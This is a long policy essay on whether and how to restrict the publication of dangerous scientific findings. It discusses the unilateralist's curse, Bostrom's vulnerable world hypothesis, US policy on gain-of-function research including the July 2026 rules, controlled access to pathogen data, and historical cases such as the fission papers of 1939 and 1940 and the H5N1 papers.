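*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is mostly beneficial. Dissenters already risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, so a general rule of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. The essay argues that those who want silence should point to specific harms instead. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution but argues that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. Morland and his editors at *The Progressive* are a counterexample, since they thought that publishing would do good. Bostrom and colleagues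 use their case to illustrate the curse, though they don't claim to know that publishing was a mistake.

Ellsberg's case is harder for Bostrom and colleagues. If everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers had voted on whether to leak them, he would presumably have lost. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that many of those people had taken part in what the papers revealed, whereas everyone in the model is assumed to want the common good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, but outsiders can't easily judge documents they haven't seen.

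Deferring to colleagues therefore makes more sense for a dangerous fact of nature than for evidence of official misconduct. The other 19 laboratories have no special reason to hide the vaccine result, so the microbiologist can treat their reluctance to publish as some evidence of danger. An official who finds records of unlawful experiments learns much less from the reluctance of the colleagues who ran them, because they have a motive to hide the records.

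### The argument from abuse

The strongest general case against letting an agency decide has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Secrecy hides the evidence that people need to judge whether it is justified.
2. Officials gain from secrecy.
3. Outsiders can't correct officials who abuse it.
4. The power to keep knowledge secret therefore costs more than it saves.

The premise that secrecy hides the evidence is largely true. The public learned why officials had suppressed the plutonium papers only when a later government opened the files. But insiders with clearance can inspect some secret decisions, as the oversight office does when it checks classification guides. Secrecy also hides the cases where it worked. The premise therefore makes it harder both to defend the power to classify and to show that this power does more harm than good.

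Whether officials gain from secrecy depends on what they are hiding. An agency that conceals its own negligence may avoid a lawsuit, but it gets no such benefit from suppressing an outside scientist's vaccine paper. Officials may still want to suppress the paper to avoid blame for a future attack or to look important. These motives lead more often to overclassification than to hiding crimes.

Outsiders can sometimes correct abuses of secrecy. Other scientists can rediscover a fact of nature, and leakers, journalists and courts sometimes expose secret records. But correction may take decades and depend on luck, as it did when Judith Loether came across the report on her father's plane crash. Records of official conduct are the hardest to recover, because nobody can rediscover the contents of a destroyed memo through research.

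Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow without some estimate of the harm that secrecy prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency's needless secrecy causes 30 deaths a year. If its justified secrecy removes a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, it prevents an average of 20 deaths a year, and the public would be better off without the power. If the attack would kill 10 million, it prevents an average of 2,000 deaths a year, and the power is worth keeping despite the abuse.

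A dishonest agency can exaggerate the danger, and outsiders may be unable to check its figures. But they can at least ask whether that kind of information could plausibly cause a catastrophe, as a way to make smallpox resist vaccines might, and a report that could embarrass an agency's lawyers could not. The risk of abuse is therefore a convincing argument against letting officials classify whatever they consider damaging, but a much weaker one against a power limited to a few catastrophic technologies.

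### A weapon that anyone could make

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Szilard could ask other physicists not to publish anything that might lead to the same discovery. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining would spread the secret.

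A voluntary norm would probably fail here. One physicist could publish because he thought the norm foolish, and a single reader could then destroy a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so if they could, and that no punishment would deter them. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might reduce the overall risk by only 5% or 10%, because in many scenarios even a few of them could devastate civilisation.

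Bostrom expects that giving an agency the power to censor such discoveries would also fail. If the government closed physics departments, the displaced students would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret, and scientists abroad would find it independently. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". He argues that only constant surveillance could reliably stop individuals from using a weapon like this, and that some form of global government might have to make every country adopt such surveillance.

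Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists and doesn't say whether surveillance on that scale would be worth its dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The thought experiment shows that voluntary norms can't handle every possible hazard. It supports legal secrecy only when the information is all that many people lack to cause enormous harm, and even then mainly to gain time. Real nuclear weapons don't meet this condition because they also require scarce material, but a pathogen might come closer if amateurs no longer needed laboratory skill to make it.

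### An honest agency under a dishonest government

Even if an agency withholds only dangerous technical findings, corrects its mistakes and releases everything else, a dishonest government could later take office, replace the directors and use the same secrecy powers to hide its crimes.

This is likely to happen eventually if the power never expires. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, 80 years or twenty presidential terms ago. If each term brought a 5% chance of a government willing to abuse secrecy, the chance of at least one such government in that time would be 64%, the same figure as for the 20 laboratories. A power that lapsed after two terms would face a risk of about 10%. (The 5% is invented, and successive governments are not really independent of each other.)

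A dishonest government could also write its own secrecy law, so the honest agency isn't solely to blame for later abuse. But passing a new law takes time and alerts opponents, whereas an inherited agency already has trained staff, legal precedents and public trust. Its good record may make the abuse harder to notice, because people have learned to believe its warnings. Bostrom similarly worries that a world government could end political progress if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it.

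He also gives a reason not to wait. A system for controlling dangerous technology may take years to build, while a new discovery may come with little warning. Delay could be disastrous if the easy weapon is possible, but building the system early gives every later government a chance to misuse it.

A narrow power partly resolves this. If the law covers only a short list of catastrophic weapon designs, a dishonest government can't easily use it to hide a crash report or an illegal experiment, though it might try to stretch the definitions. A power to classify anything that might damage national security would be far easier to abuse, especially if it covers the government's own records. The danger of inherited power therefore counts most against broad, permanent powers. Only a hazard close to Bostrom's easy weapon seems serious enough to justify forcing private scientists to keep quiet.

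The vaccine paper is dangerous enough for the unilateralist's curse to matter, but carrying out the attack would still take skill and a suitable pathogen. A panel that included scientists with clearance would probably judge the paper better than the microbiologist or a security official could alone. The microbiologist could still publish against the panel's advice, so some risk would remain, but the panel would have no power that a dishonest government could later abuse.

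## Legal measures short of a ban on publication

Some legal measures put pressure on a microbiologist without forbidding her to publish. A funder can attach conditions to her grant, an archive can refuse her its data, and a court can enforce a contract she signed or make her pay damages for harm she caused. These measures are harder to ignore than a panel's advice and usually raise fewer free speech problems than a court order against publication. A condition restricts her less if she can refuse it and still publish. Any of these measures is more dangerous if officials can use it to punish research they dislike.

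### The gray area and the 1985 directive

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was getting American technology through universities and conferences. In August 1982 officials invoked export rules to have scores of papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel led by former Cornell president Dale Corson published its report on the problem, *Scientific Communication and National Security*.

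The Corson panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology but very little of it through open science. It wanted to leave almost all university research unrestricted and to classify the small part with obvious military importance. Between the two it described a "gray area" of research that might justify limited controls without classification. Research belonged there only if it met all four of these conditions:

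- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both military and civilian uses and involved production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

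The panel proposed contract terms for government-funded work in the gray area. Universities would keep citizens of certain countries out of the project, and researchers would send each manuscript to the funding agency when they sent it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. Unless it classified the work, a scientist could refuse the changes and still publish.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, made classification the only way to restrict federally funded fundamental research, unless a statute provides another. "Fundamental research" means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The directive told agencies to decide whether to classify such work before awarding a grant.

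The directive makes it harder for officials to punish a scientist quietly, because they have to go through formal classification. But it only lets them keep the vaccine paper secret or leave it entirely open, when a six-month delay might have been enough.

Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the directive was still in force, and the Defense Department repeated this in 2010. No president appears to have revoked it since. The government's July 2026 policy on biological research lists four earlier policies it replaces, and the directive isn't among them. A president could withdraw the directive at any time, though, because it is not a statute.

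### The July 2026 policy on biological research

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written new rules. The funding ban in those rules, which the United States Government (2026) dated July 20, 2026, covers any work on a biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily or making a vaccine less effective against it. (The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image molecules.)

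The policy's definition of "significant negative societal consequences" can include an information hazard. The government can therefore refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it.

Suppose the microbiologist applies for a federal grant to find out why the vaccine failed. She must first attest in writing whether her project meets the definition of dangerous research or of "potential" dangerous research. The second category covers research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes but isn't banned outright. If she thinks her project may meet either definition, she writes a first analysis of its risks and benefits with a review committee at her university. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no stake in the project.

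If the agency is interested, she and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to avoid a banned outcome. These go to a single board for the whole government, the independent third-party review body. Its members are officials and outside experts, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies can give it information. The board should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or 30 days for an expedited review. It makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides whether to fund the work.

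If the microbiologist attests that her project raises no concern, the board may audit her, and it can check up to 25% of such attestations each year. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording makes it easier to bring lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money.

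Under the policy, a scientist who accidentally produces a dangerous result must stop work and tell her university and funder within 24 hours. She can lose her funding for failing to recognise such a result as well as for hiding it. But the policy does not expressly forbid her to publish the result once she has reported it.

The policy places few demands on journals. If a journal tells authors to identify this kind of research in their cover letters, the authors must also describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that their funder required. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Editors still decide what to print, and the policy sets no penalty for publishing.

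Purely computational work is exempt from the rules unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country on the government's list of concern. A scientist can take federal money to write software that designs new biological agents, but the rules apply once she proposes to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor work combining biology and AI. The article also describes an open letter from June 2026 in which technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening restricts what people can buy but not what they can publish. It could partly make up for the computational exemption, because a design can't infect anyone until someone makes the agent.

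### Whether a scientist can refuse the conditions

A scientist who turns down federal money can still do the research and publish it, because the government accepts that it would need a new law to stop privately funded work. Her employer may stop her, though. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for potentially dangerous research that other funders support and report it to the government every year. The policy "strongly" encourages universities to have plans for stopping such research, but doesn't ban it. NIH's notice of June 2025, which the University of Maine quotes, had already applied the suspension to "unfunded collaborations/projects".

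The US Constitution limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can choose what its money pays for but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Restrictions on speech within a programme may also be unlawful. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University, which had refused an NIH contract that required the agency's approval before researchers published preliminary results about an artificial heart device. The judge found that the requirement was too vague and unlawfully restrained speech.

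That ruling matters for the part of the July policy that lets the plan for reducing risk include "information sharing management". A funder could use this phrase to require the microbiologist to leave something out of her paper. Her research is unclassified, so the 1985 directive allows such a restriction only if a statute provides for it. The policy cites a provision of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, but it isn't clear that this provision authorises limits on publication. A funder that only wants advance notice of the paper, as the Corson panel proposed, would face much less legal risk.

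### Scientists' objections

ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease.

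The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the line between dangerous and "potential" dangerous research is ambiguous. The text supports this objection. One part lets agencies fund potentially dangerous research after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan states that it is "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. The text also gives two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

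Vague rules do more damage when the penalties are high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a borderline project would bring a laboratory $300,000 and that auditors have a 25% chance of checking its attestation. If they decided that the attestation was wrong, the laboratory would lose five years of grants worth $1 million a year. If q is the chance that auditors would consider the project dangerous, the laboratory expects to lose

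0.25 × q × $5 million

by going ahead. This is more than $300,000 if q is above 24%, so it would drop only the projects that looked fairly likely to break the rules.

The university has more to lose. If it receives $200 million a year for life sciences, five years without funding would cost it $1 billion, so it is better off stopping the project if q is above 0.12%. This threshold is close to the 0.1% used by the official who classified nearly everything. The government would surely not impose the maximum penalty every time, so a real university would be less cautious. A clearer definition would also help, because it would bring q close to zero for harmless projects. Scientists could instead send every doubtful project to the board, but the board would then struggle to answer within 90 days.

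Gronvall also objected that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will do, which is why they run it, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article. The policy partly allows for this by excluding outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. Allen Segal of ASM argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. Safer facilities and training would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't do much to stop somebody from misusing a published result.

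### The projects NIH paused

The best evidence of how officials might misuse the power comes from 2025, when NIH had to decide which grants the executive order covered. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that might qualify and removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered a pause on all the projects they had identified.

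NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli sent a letter flagging another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended awards that involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and didn't use pathogens directly. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list.

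NIH defended the pause as temporary and said the new policy would settle each case. When the policy came out a year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects on hold until the agency wrote its own requirements. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed none. The agency had published a draft biosafety policy in August, but that was meant to replace its older rules on genetic engineering. The deadlines for creating the review board and issuing guidance fell in October and November, and it isn't clear that the agencies met either.

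This looks more like overcaution than punishment, since nobody has shown that NIH's leaders were hostile to tuberculosis research. But an official who did want to punish a line of research could use the same method, overruling the staff who knew the science and calling the suspension temporary. The laboratory might lose its people before anyone reviewed the decision. The July policy sets out no appeal for a scientist who thinks the board or her funder is wrong.

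NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that the review board would stop funding agencies from evaluating their own work. The board must publish its members' names and report on its recommendations each year, which will help. But the agencies create the board and make the final decision, and the president's office must approve their plans for carrying out the policy. A Senate bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* would set up a review board by statute. That board would be harder for a later president to abolish, but it would also belong to the executive branch.

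These details matter more because scientists distrust the government on other issues too. AIBS (2026), an association for the biological sciences, reports that it and 70 other organisations have asked Congress to block a proposed White House rule on federal grants in general, because they fear political interference at NIH.

### Controlled access to data

A different kind of measure lets scientists do the experiment and publish their conclusions, but controls who can have the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for data that could be used to train an AI model to design more dangerous viruses. It cites two biology models that did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left certain viral data out of their training. The controls would cover only newly created data and would not try to recall what people have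 already downloaded, which would be hopeless.

The proposal has five levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below (most biological data) | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts or escape detection | Verified identity |
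| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes possible pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, users would work in a "trusted research environment". A researcher sends her program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY, a system in England, already does this with health records. For access at these levels, a researcher would have to prove her identity, and she and her institution would have to sign an agreement to use the data only for approved projects in the public interest. She might also need biosecurity training, and software would monitor for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in downloads.

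Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would choose the level before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check that choice by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body. Restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Under a rule like that, Chinese laboratories could have shared the coronavirus sequence in January 2020 without waiting for permission.

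Bloomfield and colleagues stress the need for clear rules. Earlier American policies depended on whether scientists "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious. The policies often left that judgment to committees that didn't know the field, so two committees could decide the same case differently, and scientists spent time arguing about which rules applied to them. Yet the proposal uses the same phrase, defining each restricted level as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. Bloomfield and colleagues admit their definitions are a first attempt and want the board to replace them with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

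Specific rules have drawbacks too. The July policy moved from lists to a general test of risk, presumably because a list can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. A public list of the most dangerous data would also be an attention hazard. But a list is a much fairer basis for punishment, because a scientist can check it before she starts work. Bloomfield and colleagues' levels might also be wrong. They are based on the assumption that a model needs experimental data on what viruses do, but some models already predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone.

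A scientist who rejects the conditions can't use the archive, but she can still publish work based on other data. The law would restrict a scientist who created the data more, because it would forbid her to post the dataset online. That is close to a prior restraint, even if she can publish every conclusion she drew from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to bind everyone, including scientists with private money, because a rule for grantees alone would leave out much of the field. They suggest that NIH might adopt the rules first as a grant condition if Congress is slow. A scientist could then avoid the rules by refusing the grant, so this version would protect free speech better but be easier to evade.

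Gatekeepers can also block work they dislike by refusing or delaying access. NIH committees already decide who can see certain human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that the committees take months and that some refusals seem arbitrary or aimed at "disfavored lines of study". Rejected applicants often suspect bias, so the complaints don't prove it, but scientists have little or no chance to appeal and find out. A deadline for decisions and an independent appeal would make it harder for committees to use delay to hide a bad reason for blocking work.

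### Liability and contracts

A government could also let victims sue a scientist whose publication helped an attacker. She could still publish whatever she liked but might have to pay damages. In the United States, the lawsuit would probably fail unless she had intended to help the attacker, as the publisher of *Hit Man* conceded it had. Courts are reluctant to make publishers pay even for inaccurate information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable.

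Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst harms. If a microbiologist has assets worth $500,000, a court can't take more than that from her, whether her paper leads to one death or 100,000. Requiring laboratories to carry insurance would help, because insurers would have a reason to review dangerous work before covering it. But they would find it hard to set premiums for a disaster that has never happened.

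Officials can use private lawsuits to punish critics. In 1960 L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the *New York Times* over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, and a local jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), partly because fear of such damages could silence critics as effectively as a criminal law.

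A contract can be very effective against the people who sign it, but it can't stop another laboratory that hasn't signed it from publishing the same discovery. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect newspapers from being sued for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. A scientist who agrees to keep a result confidential may likewise have to pay damages if she publishes it.

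Companies have used such terms to hide results that would cost them money. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked as well as the leading brand. The brand's maker had paid for the study, and the contract required its written consent before she could publish. She withdrew her paper in 1995, shortly before it was due to appear in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The journal published it only in 1997, after the company gave in to public pressure. Many universities now refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication, but accept a short delay so that the sponsor can apply for patents.

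## Voluntary rules among researchers and editors

Voluntary norms aren't legally binding, but scientists have used them to keep dangerous findings out of print. At other times, such norms have failed to stop even one paper. A norm is most likely to hold if few people could publish the finding, they agree that it is dangerous, those who withhold it still get credit, and anyone who publishes it anyway is penalized.

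Suppose the microbiologist and several other laboratories all have the vaccine result. She will keep quiet if

(1 − k) × C < s × V + D

where C is the credit she would get by publishing, k is the share of it she keeps if she withholds the paper, s is the chance that all the others stay silent, V is the value she puts on preventing the harm, and D is what breaking the norm would cost her. The left side is what silence costs her. The right side is what she gets in return, since her silence prevents harm only if nobody else publishes, but she avoids the penalty either way.

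In an invented example, C is 10, V is 8, D is 1, and each of the other laboratories has a 5% chance of publishing. With three other laboratories, s is 86% and the right side is about 7.9. She publishes if she would lose all the credit by staying quiet, but not if she can keep half of it. With 30 others, s falls to 21% and the right side to about 2.7, so she would have to keep about three quarters of the credit to stay quiet. This makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because even a cautious scientist has a reason to publish if she expects somebody else to.

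### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard tried to organise a norm of this kind in 1935, before there were any dangerous results to withhold. He proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share such results only among themselves. British physicists thought his idea for a chain reaction was unworkable, and at the time it was. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent on it.

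News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, and physicists in New York and Paris set out to measure how many were released. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

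On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that physicists might need to stop publishing and that he would send a cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy but said he would accept a majority decision, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent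 British physicists promised their support. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr accepted the plan, though he doubted it would work.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to be first to raise money for it. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of American physics were promoting it. Copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news agency had also reported, wrongly, that the Washington group had already announced the French result. In his last cable, Joliot said his opinion was "to publish now".

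On April 22 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. In Germany, three scientists sent the authorities two separate letters about the possibilities. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. Weart says that Szilard's plan had come "within an inch of success", which seems a little overstated. Only a few groups could have published, but they disagreed about the danger, and Joliot risked losing his funding if he kept quiet but risked nothing by publishing. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him that the others would keep their word.

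In April 1940 the American government still wouldn't act, and an admiral attending its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper on nuclear reactors, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Szilard had also noticed that secrecy was hardest on young physicists who had not yet established themselves, and he suggested a fund to compensate them. When he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

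On June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, that contained an important step towards plutonium. They hadn't seen what their work had to do with fission, and weren't defying anyone. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Soon after becoming chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors, on his own initiative, to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without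 government involvement.

Breit's plan succeeded partly because it protected authors' credit better and partly because an author who refused would have had trouble finding an American journal. The war probably mattered more. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The committee also caught papers that an honour system would have missed, because an author like McMillan or Abelson can't withhold a paper he doesn't know is dangerous.

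The graphite measurement was probably the most valuable secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that graphite wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but the German project was small, and in 1942 the army stopped treating it as a likely source of weapons. The silence also aroused suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

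### The microbiology journals in 2002 and 2003

Biologists took up the question after the mousepox paper and the anthrax letters of 2001. Some authors asked the American Society for Microbiology, which published 11 journals, to let them omit critical details that somebody might misuse. Its president, Ronald Atlas, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on July 23, 2002, asking it to arrange a meeting of publishers, according to Defrancesco's *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny*. At that meeting in January 2003, Atlas said the society had feared that agreeing to such requests would make experiments impossible to repeat (Atlas 2003, *Preserving Scientific Integrity and Safeguarding Our Citizens*).

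The American Society for Microbiology adopted its own rules for papers on the organisms and toxins most likely to interest terrorists. Its editors would examine these papers closely, but articles still had to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. An editor who thought a paper dangerous could therefore ask for changes or reject it, but was not supposed to publish it without the method.

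The day after the January meeting, editors and others drafted the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *Science*. They agreed that when an editor judged a paper more likely to harm society than to help it, the paper should "be modified, or not be published". They admitted they could not define which information was too dangerous to publish.

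The rules affected very few papers. *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2003) gives early figures, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gives later ones.

| Journals | Period | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | 2001–2002 | 14,000 | 2 | Published with minor changes |
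| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | Two months around the start of 2003 | Over 2,000 | 20 | Published unchanged |
| American Society for Microbiology | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | Sent for extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group (biology) | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | None rejected for security reasons |

Dangerous papers may be this rare, but editors may also have failed to recognise them, or authors may have left out the worst details before submitting. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and Rappert complains that reviewers have published little about how they reach their decisions. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, said at the time that he had studied pathogens for 50 years and couldn't make such judgements himself, so he didn't see how editors could.

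Besides preventing terrorism, the editors wanted to avoid government regulation. Eckard Wimmer, a signatory whose own team had made poliovirus from scratch, said that officials had warned scientists the government might "put the screws on" if they did nothing. Three of the 32 signatories worked for the government. The threat of regulation probably helped bring the editors together, but it also gave them a reason to adopt a rule that looked responsible and changed very little.

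A rule for journals also does not cover papers that authors post online themselves. *Preprinting Microbiology*, a 2017 article, says that preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, need checks like those at traditional journals. Without such checks, an author rejected by a journal can post the paper online the same day.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The hardest test of the journals' norm came when two teams with American funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread by air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had infected more than 500 people and killed about 60% of them, but it rarely spread between people.

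Fouchier had served on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and used the code when he began the project. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said that such a code makes people think about the issues but can't tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable (interview in Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015).

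Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The American government sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which voted unanimously in December against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board would accept publication only if the papers left out the key information needed to repeat the experiments. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* notes that the board did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

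But nobody had set up a system for deciding who those people were, and American policy left little room for anything between open publication and classification. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts who had more information about the experiments recommended publishing both papers in full.

In March the board considered revised papers and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist in the minority, argued that the revised papers were still "immediately and directly enabling" for anyone who wanted to repeat the work. He also worried about accidents, because he believed an old flu strain had returned in 1977 after escaping from a Russian laboratory.

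In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues voluntarily agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says they extended the pause by almost eight months before three of the leading researchers called for work to resume. The group formally ended it after a year.

The pause held much better than the attempt at redaction. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and if they all stopped, none would fall behind a rival. They defended the research as safe and said they wanted time to deal with the public debate, so they could pause without agreeing that it was dangerous. But the group that started the pause also decided when to end it, and critics such as Osterholm had no vote.

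*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, but Fouchier first had to resolve a dispute with the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials had wanted to block publication and found that export control was their only legal tool. European Union rules require a licence to export certain technology from the union, including technology for handling viruses like Fouchier's, but exempt "basic scientific research". In April the government told Fouchier that sending his final paper to *Science* in the United States counted as an export. He at first refused to apply for a licence, although he risked up to six years in prison, but then applied under protest and received one at the end of April. *Science* published the paper on June 22, according to the European Society for Virology (2015).

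Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that scientists don't need export licences to publish research. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would need a permit too. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on the grounds that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had already received his licence. The appeals court didn't decide whether the experiment was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence.

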